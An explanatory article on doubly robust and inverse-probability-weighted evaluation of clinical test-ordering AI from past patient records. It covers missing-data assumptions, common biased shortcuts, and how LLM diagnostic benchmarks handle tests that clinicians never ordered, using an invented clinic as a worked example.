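# Doubly robust evaluation of clinical test-ordering AI from past patient records

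## What is being estimated, and from which records

A test-ordering AI recommends which medical test a patient should have next and when to stop testing and settle on a diagnosis. Before a hospital uses such a system, its clinicians will want to know how much testing it would order and how many patients would leave with the wrong diagnosis. A trial on new patients could measure both, but trials are slow, and a bad system would harm the people in them. Past patient records are already available, but clinicians chose the tests in them, so the records have no result for any test that the AI would have ordered and the clinician skipped.

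Doubly robust estimation uses two fitted models to evaluate a test-ordering AI from past patient records. One models how clinicians chose tests, and the other models the costs that follow from a patient's recorded history. Given enough data and some assumptions about the records, the estimate will be close to the true value if either model is correct. The method comes from the statistics of missing data. It is closely related to off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning, which uses data produced by one decision rule to estimate how another would have performed.

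Clinicians could order tests much better than they do. *Deciding What to Measure* (von Kleist, 2025) cites a review of 63 studies from 15 countries covering 47 diagnostic tests. Clinicians underused 17 of the tests in more than half of cases and overused 11 in more than half. Von Kleist also cites a finding that 44% of diagnostic errors in the United States arise in the testing phase, when someone fails to order a test, report its result or follow it up.

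### An agent and a classifier

Machine-learning researchers call the underlying task active feature acquisition. A feature is any item of information about a patient, such as a symptom, a blood value or a scan, and acquiring it costs something. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) traces the idea back to medical expert systems such as Pathfinder, from 1992, and to decision trees that take the cost of each measurement into account. In active feature acquisition, each choice can depend on the results so far, so two patients with the same complaint may get quite different tests, whereas a fixed panel is the same for everyone.

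*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-Varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the process with a simplified heart-attack case. A patient arrives with chest pain. The doctor orders a $100 blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. After seeing the result, the doctor orders coronary angiography, an invasive imaging procedure for the heart's arteries. Its cost may be much higher because it can harm the patient. The doctor then stops testing and makes a diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis adds a misclassification cost.

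The automated version divides the doctor's work between an agent and a classifier. The agent takes in the findings so far and outputs either the next order or a signal to stop. The classifier takes in the findings available at that point and outputs a diagnosis, so it has to work both for patients who had angiography and for those who did not. Any evaluation measures the two together, so the same agent will look better with a better classifier because its orders will lead to fewer mistakes.

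### The record and the two policies

Each past patient's record contains the tests that clinicians ordered, the results, and the label, which is the patient's true condition. Von Kleist and colleagues assume that every record has a label. This assumption fails where only tested patients get a diagnosis.

The clinicians' ordering policy, $\pi_\beta$, is the probabilistic rule by which clinicians chose the tests (the "behaviour policy" or "retrospective policy" in technical papers). Nobody wrote this rule down, so an analyst has to infer it from the orders. The candidate policy, $\pi_\alpha$, is the rule under evaluation (the "target policy"). It exists as code, so an analyst can run it on any recorded history and see which test it would order next. It uses only the results that its own earlier orders would have revealed, whereas clinicians could also act on things they saw but never recorded.

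The quantity to estimate is the policy value, the average cost per patient if the candidate policy were in charge:

$$J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} C_a^t(\pi_\alpha)\Big]}_{\text{tests}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[C_{mc}(\pi_\alpha)\big]}_{\text{wrong diagnoses}}$$

Here $C_a^t(\pi_\alpha)$ is the cost of the tests ordered at step $t$ under the candidate policy, and $C_{mc}(\pi_\alpha)$ is the misclassification cost of the final diagnosis. Because the policy value measures cost, lower is better. Adding the two costs requires a common unit, so someone has to decide how many $100 blood tests are equivalent to one missed heart attack. The misclassification cost can also treat a missed heart attack as worse than a false alarm. If every wrong diagnosis costs 1 and every right one costs 0, the misclassification part of the policy value is the error rate.

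The first half needs the missing results too. Whether the candidate policy would stop after the blood test or go on to angiography depends on a troponin value that the record may lack.

Training an agent means searching for a policy that makes a sum of this kind small. According to Aronsson and colleagues, most methods search using complete data, with every feature and label present, and assume that the agent will then be used on patients from the same distribution. In *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data*, Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues (2026) write that complete data is still commonly assumed, and object that medical records often contain only the tests ordered for each patient.

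Von Kleist observes that earlier studies often scored agents as if they could choose only from the tests clinicians had ordered, and rarely made this explicit. A hospital that installs the system will let it order tests that clinicians would have skipped, so such a score doesn't measure how the system would perform in use. To avoid this mistake, he proposes defining the target quantity before choosing a method to estimate it.

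### An unordered test as a missing value

Causal inference has a notation for what would have happened. A potential outcome is the outcome that a patient would have had under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. The usual example is a drug: one potential outcome with it, another without it, and the world reveals only one of them. For test ordering, let $A_i = 1$ if clinicians ordered test $i$ and $A_i = 0$ if they did not. The potential outcome $X_i(1)$ is the result that the test would have shown had someone ordered it. The record then contains

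$$X_i = \begin{cases} X_i(1) & \text{if } A_i = 1 \\ \text{"?"} & \text{if } A_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

A woman with chest pain who went home without a blood test still had some concentration of troponin in her blood that afternoon. The value existed, and a decision kept it out of the record. This is why methods for missing data apply at all, and also why they need care, since the person who made the decision was trying to guess the value. (The formula also takes it that testing changes neither the patient's underlying values nor the label, which is doubtful for a procedure like angiography that can cause bleeding.)

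Costs under the candidate policy are also potential outcomes. The misclassification cost $C_{mc}(\pi_\alpha)$ is what a patient would have incurred had the candidate policy chosen her tests. These costs are hard to find only because the results marked "?" are missing. With complete records, an analyst could show the agent the chest pain, let it order a test, reveal the stored result, and repeat until the agent stopped. The analyst would then compare the classifier's diagnosis with the label and average the costs over patients to get the policy value.

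*Learning-To-Measure* (2025) also treats unmeasured features as potential outcomes in the same way. It describes the conditions for recovering them as closely analogous to those of off-policy evaluation, which addresses much the same problem in different terms.

### Why the result is missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing, and made "missing at random" a central condition. Statisticians now classify missing data by what the missingness depends on.

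Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when missingness does not depend on patients' values, meaning that $P(A \mid X(1), Y) = P(A)$, where $Y$ is the label. The review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* gives the examples of a dropped test tube and broken equipment. Patients whose results are lost this way are a random sample of all patients, so the patients who still have results are representative. Test ordering is rarely MCAR, because clinicians are supposed to choose tests based on the patient.

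Even MCAR gaps can mislead a method that ignores which features were available. Rezvan and colleagues construct a small problem in which one cheap feature, the pointer, reveals which of two other cheap features equals the label. The budget covers either two cheap features or one expensive feature that matches the label three times in four. With complete data, the best plan is to acquire the pointer and then the feature it points to, which gives perfect accuracy. Suppose instead that each feature is missing from the training records with probability $p$, independently of everything else. The method then estimates that starting with the pointer gives an accuracy of only $1 - p/2$, because the feature it points to is often missing and the method has to guess. Once $p$ exceeds one half, the expensive feature looks better, and more data does not correct this. A troponin test that is useful mainly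 for choosing the next test could be undervalued in the same way.

Data are missing at random (MAR) when missingness depends only on recorded values. The name is misleading because MAR data can look far from random. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) uses the example of blood pressure in routine health records. Doctors measure it more often in older people and people with cardiovascular disease, who also tend to have higher pressure. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 patients, the reading is missing for 80% of young people without cardiovascular disease and 10% of elderly people with it. Recorded pressures are therefore higher overall than unrecorded ones. Within any group of the same age and disease status, the two distributions match, so the recorded readings can stand in for the missing ones.

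In a sequence of tests, the recorded values include earlier results. If cardiologists order angiography mostly for patients with high troponin, and the troponin value is in the record, angiography results can still be missing at random (MAR). *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses a stricter version of this assumption, in which missingness depends only on features that every record contains. The features it considers do not change during testing.

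All other missing data are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that missingness depends on values absent from the record. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index. Among patients whose records are otherwise alike, a clinician can see who is overweight and is more likely to weigh those patients and record the result. Recorded values will then be higher than unrecorded ones within every group an analyst could form from the record. Missingness can also depend on some other unrecorded value, as when a doctor orders troponin because the patient looks grey but writes down only "chest pain". For test orders, the condition that rules this out is called no unobserved confounding. Von Kleist and colleagues show that this condition amounts to MAR if testing doesn't change the patient's values.

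No one can tell from the records alone whether they are MAR or MNAR. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call the MAR assumption fundamentally untestable, because a test would require the values that nobody recorded. The case for it has to come from knowledge of how the clinic works.

### An invented clinic

In a made-up example, a clinic has seen 1,000 patients with the same complaint and can order one test. Triage nurses rated 600 patients low-risk and 400 high-risk, and every record contains that rating. Clinicians tested a fifth of the low-risk group and four fifths of the high-risk group. Follow-up later revealed every patient's true condition, whether or not they had been tested.

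| Triage group | Patients | Tested | Not tested | Have the disease | Diagnosis from the test is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 600 | 120 | 480 | 10% | 5% |
| High-risk | 400 | 320 | 80 | 45% | 20% |

A patient without a test gets the diagnosis "healthy", which is wrong whenever the disease is present. Suppose that clinicians chose at random whom to test within each triage group. The missing results are then missing at random (MAR) given the triage rating, and the error rates in the last column also apply to the untested patients.

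The candidate policy tests everyone. Its test cost needs no estimating, since it is the price of one test per patient. With each wrong diagnosis counted as 1, the other half of the policy value is

$$\frac{600 \times 0.05 + 400 \times 0.20}{1000} = \frac{30 + 80}{1000} = 11\%.$$

An analyst at this clinic would not know the 11% figure and would have to estimate it from the records. These contain a triage rating and a label for each of the 1,000 patients, but test results for only 440 of them. The results for the other 560 are missing.

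### What the policy value takes for granted

The definition of $J$ assumes that every order gets carried out. As von Kleist and colleagues acknowledge, patients refuse tests and miss appointments, and the AI cannot compel them. Suppose that 40 of the 400 high-risk patients decline, and that they are as likely to be ill as the rest of their group. All 40 are diagnosed as healthy, and 18 of those diagnoses are wrong, compared with 8 if they had been tested. The policy's error rate rises from 11% to 12%, although neither the agent nor the classifier is at fault. An analyst with good data on refusals could build them into the policy under evaluation, but the plain policy value does not account for them.

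It also assumes what statisticians call no interference, meaning that decisions about one patient do not affect another, for example by tying up a scanner or a nurse. Von Kleist and colleagues give the counterexample of a hospital whose staff cannot keep up with a high volume of simultaneous requests, so some orders go unfilled. The invented clinic could well have this problem, because its clinicians ordered 440 tests and the candidate policy would order 1,000 for the same patients. An average over patients, each considered alone, does not account for this competition. The concern grows as the candidate policy moves further from current practice, which is also where an evaluation would be most useful.

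Measurements must also be free of error, so that each recorded value is the patient's actual value. A damaged blood sample, for example, can give a very inaccurate troponin reading. If such errors occur at the same rate after deployment, they probably do limited harm to the estimate, since the classifier would receive readings of the same quality. The problem is harder if doctors at a clinic repeat any result that looks implausible and keep only the second reading, because the records would then contain fewer errors than the first readings the AI will act on.

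Finally, future patients have to resemble past ones. If the invented clinic started to receive 400 low-risk and 600 high-risk patients per thousand, the same policy with the same classifier would be wrong for 14% of them. Moving a system to another hospital raises the same problem, because the mix of patients may differ there. Ordering habits may also differ, but von Kleist and colleagues point out that an analyst who knows how clinicians at the second hospital order tests can account for this. The analyst can substitute those habits for the candidate policy and use the first hospital's records to estimate how a classifier would perform under them.

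## Common evaluations that leave the missing tests uncorrected

An analyst who scores a candidate policy on the invented clinic's records must handle the 560 patients without a test result. Four shortcuts are common: drop the untested patients, fill in an average result, refuse any request for a test that clinicians never ordered, or use a model to make up a result. Each produces a number that looks like the policy's error rate. For a policy of testing everyone, the true error rate is 11%.

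### What each shortcut estimates

Complete-case analysis keeps only the patients who have every result the candidate policy might ask for. At the clinic, these are the 440 tested patients. The diagnosis is wrong for 6 of the 120 low-risk patients and 64 of the 320 high-risk ones, for an overall error rate of 15.9%. Each diagnosis is scored fairly, but high-risk patients make up 73% of the tested group and only 40% of the clinic, so 15.9% is the candidate policy's error rate among the people clinicians chose to test. It would be a valid estimate for the whole clinic if the results were missing completely at random (MCAR). The method also leaves few patients to analyze when there are many tests. If clinicians order each of ten tests independently for half of their patients, about one record in a thousand has all ten results.

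Mean imputation replaces a missing value with the average of the recorded ones, and conditional mean imputation uses the average among similar patients. Suppose the clinic's test gives a number, and the classifier diagnoses the disease whenever that number is above a cut-off. If group averages are filled in, all untested patients in a triage group get the same value and therefore the same diagnosis. If both averages lie below the cut-off, the classifier labels all 560 untested patients healthy, although 84 of them are ill. Adding the 70 errors among tested patients gives 154 errors in 1,000, or 15.4%. If only the high-risk average lies above the cut-off, the classifier labels all 80 untested high-risk patients ill, which is wrong for 44 of them, and the estimated error rate is 16.2%. Even accurate averages don't fix this, because a test is worth ordering when patients who otherwise look alike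 get different results, and averaging removes that variation. As far as von Kleist and colleagues know, earlier studies of active feature acquisition that filled in missing data before simulating an agent did so only with averages.

Blocking means replaying the candidate policy on each record and refusing requests for results that aren't there, so the agent carries on without them. At the clinic, a policy that tests everyone requests 1,000 tests and gets 440 results. The other 560 patients go home as "healthy", 84 of them wrongly. The total is again 154 errors, or 15.4%. This is the clinicians' own error rate, because the policy receives only the results they ordered and so repeats their decisions. A hospital that trusted the figure would conclude that testing everyone has no benefit, when it would prevent 44 wrong diagnoses per thousand patients.

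Blocking also makes different candidates score more alike. A policy that tests only high-risk patients has a true error rate of 14%, three points worse than testing everyone. Under blocking, its estimated error rate is 16.0%, and the gap shrinks to 0.6 points. Von Kleist and colleagues propose estimators that also block requests but then correct for the blocking.

If a model generates the missing results, the estimate depends on the model and can be almost anything. A model given each patient's diagnosis could always return the textbook result, positive for the ill and negative for the healthy. The classifier would then be right about all 560 untested patients, and the estimate would fall to 70 errors in 1,000, or 7%. A model that returns "normal" for every missing test gives 15.4% again.

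| Treatment of the 560 untested patients | Wrong diagnoses | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 70 of 440 | 15.9% |
| Fill in their group's average | 154 or 162 of 1,000 | 15.4% or 16.2% |
| Block the request | 154 of 1,000 | 15.4% |
| Invent a textbook result from the diagnosis | 70 of 1,000 | 7.0% |
| Test them (the truth) | 110 of 1,000 | 11.0% |

### Replaying only the tests that clinicians ordered

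Language models can now order tests and make diagnoses in conversation, and researchers have built interactive benchmarks to score them. Their designers face the same missing-data problem found in clinical records whenever a model asks for something that isn't in the case file.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses blocking in EDBench-CP, which is built from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain in MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records from one US hospital. An agent starts with the triage record and a history, orders examinations and tests one at a time at listed prices, and then submits its diagnoses. If it orders a test that the treating team never performed, the environment reports that no result is available, charges the full price and flags the step. Wu and colleagues ran ten models on 400 of the visits. The best was right about half the time,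 and the models missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment, such as heart attacks and aortic dissections.

These scores describe agents that are charged for every test they order but receive results only for tests that clinicians ordered. Together, these two rules make additional testing look like poor value, although each is reasonable alone, because inventing data would be dishonest and a hospital would have to pay for the test. At the invented clinic, extending testing from high-risk patients to everyone takes 600 more tests and prevents 30 wrong diagnoses, or 20 tests per wrong diagnosis prevented. Under EDBench-CP's rules, the agent would be charged for the same 600 tests but would receive only 120 results and prevent 6 wrong diagnoses, or 100 tests per wrong diagnosis prevented.

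The note that no result exists can also reveal information about the diagnosis. A discharge diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, is normally based on a scan, so an agent that orders the scan and learns that none exists can all but rule out the diagnosis. A doctor who ordered a scan and didn't get it could not draw that conclusion. The bias may therefore sometimes favor the agent. The flags do show how much of a score depends on absent results, but keeping only the unflagged visits would not fix the problem. The agent and the clinicians happened to agree on those visits, so the result would be a form of complete-case analysis.

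*MedicalOS* (Zhu and Wu, 2025) tested a system of language-model agents on 214 written cases, each with about five recorded findings. The system ordered 415 examinations. For 87 of them, about a fifth, the case contained nothing similar, and the system continued without a result. When a case contained a similar finding, the system received that instead, so a request for an abdominal ultrasound could return the report of a physical examination of the abdomen. This substitution is a crude form of imputation, and it can make an agent's orders look more or less useful than they were, depending on what the substitute contains.

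### Inventing the missing results

Microsoft's MAI-DxO prompts one language model to play a panel of five doctors who debate the next question or test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark, SDBench, which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive encounters. A second language model, the Gatekeeper, has the whole case file, including the final diagnosis, and answers the panel's questions and test requests.

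In pilot studies, a significant fraction of requests were for details or tests absent from the published cases. The Gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available". Nori and colleagues dropped this reply because it signalled which lines of inquiry the published case hadn't followed and discouraged reasonable alternatives. The Gatekeeper now makes up a finding consistent with the rest of the case and doesn't mark it as synthetic. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and synthetic, for clues that could leak the diagnosis. They flagged eight but, after discussion, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

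That review checks for giveaways in single answers. It can't show whether the synthetic findings are right on average, because each finding can be plausible for its patient while the whole set contains too few atypical results. Real patients with a disease sometimes have normal results. If the Gatekeeper returns each test's most likely result, such patients will be too rare, and the benchmark will move towards the clinic's 7% error rate. Doctors and AI systems get their findings from the same Gatekeeper, which makes comparisons between them fairer, but whoever orders more of the missing tests stands to benefit more from the shortage of atypical results.

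In the 2025 paper, MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed 79.9% of cases at an estimated $2,397 per case, while physicians correctly diagnosed 20% at $2,963. A later study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it scored 83%, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials and 22% for physicians without them. On a new set of more typical emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and physicians 47%. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, where real test results could replace the Gatekeeper's answers.

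*ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained model to fill in missing test results. It covers 150,000 cases from hospital records. The agent receives a test's recorded result if there is one, and otherwise a prediction from a small language model called ClinLab. Chen and colleagues trained ClinLab by removing one laboratory value at a time from a record and having the model predict it from everything else, including the diagnoses and the course of the hospital stay. On held-out values, its median error was 3.7%, but it missed 23% of abnormal results, which are often the reason for ordering a test. Predicting these held-out values was probably also easier than predicting the results of tests that were never done. A blood sample usually yields several related values, so removing one may leave the others for ClinLab to use, whereas a patient who never had the blood test has none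 of them.

In the replacement test, one of two checks on diagnostic accuracy, Chen and colleagues replaced a share of the recorded results with ClinLab's predictions. The agent's accuracy at naming the right group of diseases was 26.0% with no results replaced, 26.4% with 10% replaced and 28.3% with 20% replaced. They interpreted this as stability, and the changes are about the size of the variation between runs. But an agent that is wrong about three times in four may not be using the results much, and replacing them would then make little difference however poor the predictions were.

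In the removal test, the environment stopped using ClinLab and returned an explicit blank for each missing result. Accuracy was 39.2% with the blanks and 35.6% with ClinLab's predictions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the blanks contain clues to the diagnosis, much as "none available" can in EDBench-CP. Alternatively, ClinLab's predictions may have misled the agent. The test can't distinguish between these explanations or show how accurate the agent would have been with the real results.

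### Hindsight in simulators and in case texts

Designers of these benchmarks have worried most about the simulator leaking the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested for this leak using 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV. Their audit, HINDAUDIT, separates three routes by which hindsight could reach an agent: the diagnosis given to the simulator, the rest of the after-the-fact record given to the simulator, and the case description the agent reads.

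To measure leakage through the simulator, Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on real laboratory results to pick a patient's diagnosis from 50 categories, then applied the same classifiers to simulated results. A leaky simulator should make the diagnosis easier to recover. They wrote down the hypothesis and pass mark for each test before running it, and found no leakage in any of the five tests of simulated results. Giving a simulator the diagnosis raised the classifiers' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and the diagnosis was always harder to recover from simulated results than from real ones.

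Some simulators lost much of the useful information. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is as informative as real results, general-purpose language models with SDBench-style instructions kept 16% to 62% of that information, depending on the model and the classifier. Simulators trained on patient records kept 70% to 84%. All of these were open models that the researchers could run locally, so the low figures may not apply to the Gatekeeper in SDBench.

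A less informative simulator can still raise an agent's score. In an exploratory analysis of 175 cases in which blood and urine tests usually settle the diagnosis, one agent was right 4 percentage points more often when the simulator had the full record and diagnosis than when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. The agent's top five diagnoses also included the right one 8 percentage points more often with the full-record simulator than with the real results. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the simulated results were too typical. When a patient's real result was normal but the disease usually makes it abnormal, the full-record simulator returned the abnormal result 61% of the time. This is a milder form of the textbook-result error from the invented clinic. The sample is small and the researchers chose it after the main tests had failed, so the finding needs repeating. The audit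 also covered only laboratory values, and a simulated scan report has far more room for a phrase that hints at the diagnosis.

The largest effect came from the case descriptions. Benchmark designers usually take these from discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Four language models read different descriptions of the same 1,053 patients and named the diagnosis without ordering any tests. They were right 25.4% of the time when given a reconstruction of what the hospital had on file at arrival (the triage record and earlier medical history), 39.7% when given a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% when given the history from the discharge summary. The gaps reappeared, slightly smaller, in 1,091 other patients under a rule fixed in advance.

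Removing the names of diagnoses, the usual precaution, left the gaps unchanged. The words that pointed to the diagnosis were often symptoms, such as "melena" (black, tarry stools) for bleeding in the gut. A patient may well have reported this on arrival, or a doctor may have thought it worth mentioning only after finding the bleed. MIMIC-IV has no history written at the bedside to check this against, so Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. Six agents that could order tests and receive real results also scored 7.2 points higher on average with the benchmark-style text, but their ranking barely changed. Such benchmarks may be good enough for choosing between two agents, but they are much less suitable for estimating how many wrong diagnoses a hospital should expect.

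Correcting for missing tests would not remove this bias. An estimator can handle every unordered test properly and still be too optimistic if the agent's history at the first step includes information that nobody had until the third step. EDBench-CP has the same risk because a language model produced its arrival histories by rewriting discharge summaries and screening them for leaked results. Zhu and colleagues recommend building cases from what staff documented at presentation, or at least reporting a score on that information alongside the main score.

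### When a simulator is defensible

An analyst can use a simulator as an outcome model by running the candidate policy many times on a patient's simulated results and averaging the costs. The average is the predicted cost for a patient with that history. Multiple imputation, a standard method for missing data, similarly fills each gap with several random draws from a fitted distribution, which preserves the variation that mean imputation removes.

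On this view the simulator should have the diagnosis, although the agent must not. Without it, the simulator would give ill and healthy patients in the same triage group the same mix of results, and the test would look almost worthless. The estimated error rate at the invented clinic would then be about 21%, if the test is equally accurate for ill and healthy patients. The simulator also has to produce results at the right frequencies. One in five of the tested high-risk patients who were ill had a false negative, so one in five of the untested high-risk patients who were ill should get one too. With those frequencies in both triage groups, the estimate is 11%.

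An analyst can check this by hiding results that are in the records, simulating them, and comparing the two sets. The comparison should include how often atypical results occur and how the candidate policy scores with each set. It should give most weight to patients who resemble the untested ones, because a simulator that does well on the clinic's 320 tested high-risk patients may do badly on low-risk patients, who account for most of the missing results. Before interpreting a stable score, the analyst should confirm that the agent uses test results at all. One of the agents in HINDAUDIT was right 20.7% of the time with real laboratory results and 19.6% with none.

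Even a simulator that passes validation has been checked only against the results of tests that clinicians ordered. Inferring that it is also accurate for the tests they skipped requires assuming that results are missing at random (MAR). If the simulator alone fills in the missing results, its errors enter the estimate uncorrected. Doubly robust estimation uses the recorded results to correct for these errors.

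Another approach is to use data with no missing values, such as AFABench, a benchmark for active feature acquisition methods. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test an agent that learns from a "teacher" algorithm. During training, the teacher uses the true label and the values of features not yet acquired to rank those features by how much each would improve the prediction. This requires complete data, which also lets an analyst compute any agent's policy value directly. The paper's datasets include census records and a synthetic task, in which no clinician decided what to measure. They are useful for comparing ways to train an agent, but a hospital that wants to know how the best agent would perform on its own patients still has to work from records with most of the tests missing.

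## Inverse probability weighting

Dropping the invented clinic's untested patients gave an error rate of 15.9% instead of 11%, because the remaining group contained too many high-risk patients. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) keeps the 440 tested patients but weights them to correct the mix. Clinicians tested one low-risk patient in five, so each tested low-risk patient counts five times, once for herself and four times for untested patients like her. Each tested high-risk patient counts 1.25 times.

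### From survey samples to unordered tests

Inverse probability weighting comes from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave a general technique for samples in which some members of a population were more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator of a population total divides each sampled value by its selection probability and adds up the results. If a survey samples one in two large firms and one in fifty small firms, it multiplies the large firms' sales by 2 and the small firms' sales by 50. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, explain a weight as the number of population units that a sampled unit represents.

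Survey designers know the selection probabilities because they choose them, but an analyst with hospital records has to estimate them. In *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994) developed weighted estimators for regressions in which some inputs are missing for some people, "either by design or happenstance". They proved that these estimators are consistent, meaning that they approach the true value as the data grow, if the inputs are missing at random (MAR) and the analyst either knows the missingness probabilities or can model them correctly. Their problem is close to that of unordered tests, where the test results are a classifier's inputs and every record has a label.

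### Why the weights recover the average

As before, $A = 1$ marks an ordered test. Let $H$ be the patient's recorded history before the decision to order (at the clinic, the triage rating). The ordering probability is $e(H) = P(A = 1 \mid H)$. Let $C(1)$ be the cost that the patient would incur if tested, and $C$ the cost that an analyst can compute from the record of a tested patient. For a policy that tests everyone, the policy value is $\mathbb{E}[C(1)]$, and

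$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A\,C}{e(H)}\right]
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A\,C(1)}{e(H)}\right] && \text{consistency} \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}[A\,C(1)\mid H]}{e(H)}\right] && \text{averaging within histories first} \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}[A\mid H]\;\mathbb{E}[C(1)\mid H]}{e(H)}\right] && \text{no unobserved confounding} \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[C(1)\mid H]\big] = \mathbb{E}[C(1)] && \text{overlap.}
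\end{aligned}
$$

Consistency means that a tested patient's record shows the result, and therefore the cost, that she would have had under the candidate policy. The second line is arithmetic. The third splits one average into two, which is valid if, among patients with the same history, the clinicians' decision was unrelated to what the test would show or who was ill. In the last line, $\mathbb{E}[A \mid H]$ equals $e(H)$ and cancels, provided $e(H)$ is above zero for every history. If the clinic had never tested low-risk patients, the formula would return 8%, with nothing to indicate an error, because 600 patients would add nothing to the sum. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the same point that reweighting the records cannot recover measurements the existing protocol never takes.

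With the clinic's 6 errors among tested low-risk patients and 64 among tested high-risk ones, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{6}{0.2} + \frac{64}{0.8}\right) = \frac{30 + 80}{1000} = 11\%.$$

The estimate equals the true value because the example has no sampling noise. In a real clinic, the 6 errors observed among low-risk patients might easily have been 9, which would have raised the estimate by 1.5 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 if all 1,000 patients had results. Low-risk patients account for nearly two thirds of the variance, although they contribute only 30 of the 110 errors.

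The weights depend on the policy under evaluation. For a policy that tests only high-risk patients, the usable records are those of tested high-risk patients and untested low-risk ones. Clinicians left 80% of low-risk patients untested, so the untested ones also get a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. They had 48 wrong diagnoses and the tested high-risk patients had 64, so the estimate is $(48 \times 1.25 + 64 \times 1.25)/1000 = 14\%$, which is again the true value.

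### Several orders in a row

Most candidate policies make several decisions per patient. Suppose that a policy orders troponin for a patient with chest pain and then, given her result, angiography. If clinicians order troponin for 80% of patients with her symptoms, and angiography for 25% of those who then have her result, a patient who received both tests gets a weight of $1/0.8 \times 1/0.25 = 5$. In general the weight is a product over steps, and von Kleist and colleagues give the estimator as

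$$\hat{J}_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i\, C_i, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\alpha(A_i^t \mid H_i^t)}{\hat{\pi}_\beta(A_i^t \mid H_i^t)},$$

where $H_i^t$ is patient $i$'s recorded history before step $t$ and the hat marks a fitted probability. If the candidate policy always makes the same choice for the same history, the numerator is 1 when clinicians made that choice and 0 when they did not. A single disagreement therefore removes the whole record, even if the clinicians merely ordered one test too many. (Estimators that assume testing has no effect on the patient can save some of these records by hiding the extra result.)

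Agreement on every step quickly becomes rare as the number of steps grows. The table starts with 1,000 records and assumes that clinicians have the same chance of agreeing with the candidate policy at each step.

| Chance of agreement per step | Weight after 10 steps | Matching records | Weight after 24 steps | Matching records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 | 349 | 12.5 | 80 |
| 80% | 9.3 | 107 | 212 | 5 |
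| 50% | 1,024 | 1 | 16.8 million | 0 |

A hospital stay can involve many more than 24 decisions. In *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*, Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018) trained a policy that decides every hour whether to order each of four blood tests. Their 2,424 test admissions averaged about 145 hourly decisions. If clinicians agreed with such a policy 95% of the time, they would agree with it throughout an average-length admission about once in 1,600 cases. Cheng and colleagues weighted each hour's reward only by the product of the probability ratios up to that hour, which keeps early weights small. This helps when estimating the cost of tests, but a wrong diagnosis comes at the end of the stay, so it needs the full product.

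Unequal weights do further damage. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of usable records when all of them have the same weight and falls as the weights become more uneven. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes it as the number of full-information examples that the data can supply. At the clinic, 120 weights of 5 and 320 weights of 1.25 give an effective sample size of 286, so the 440 test results are worth roughly 286 equally weighted ones. If 100 records have a weight of 10 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is only 4. The measure ignores costs, so it is a rough guide to precision.

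The effective sample size can be very low in published evaluations of treatment policies, which use the same weights. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that recommends drug and fluid doses every four hours. With 500 held-out patients, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. A model trained just to imitate the clinicians' decisions reached only 2.46, because small differences at each step compounded over the stay.

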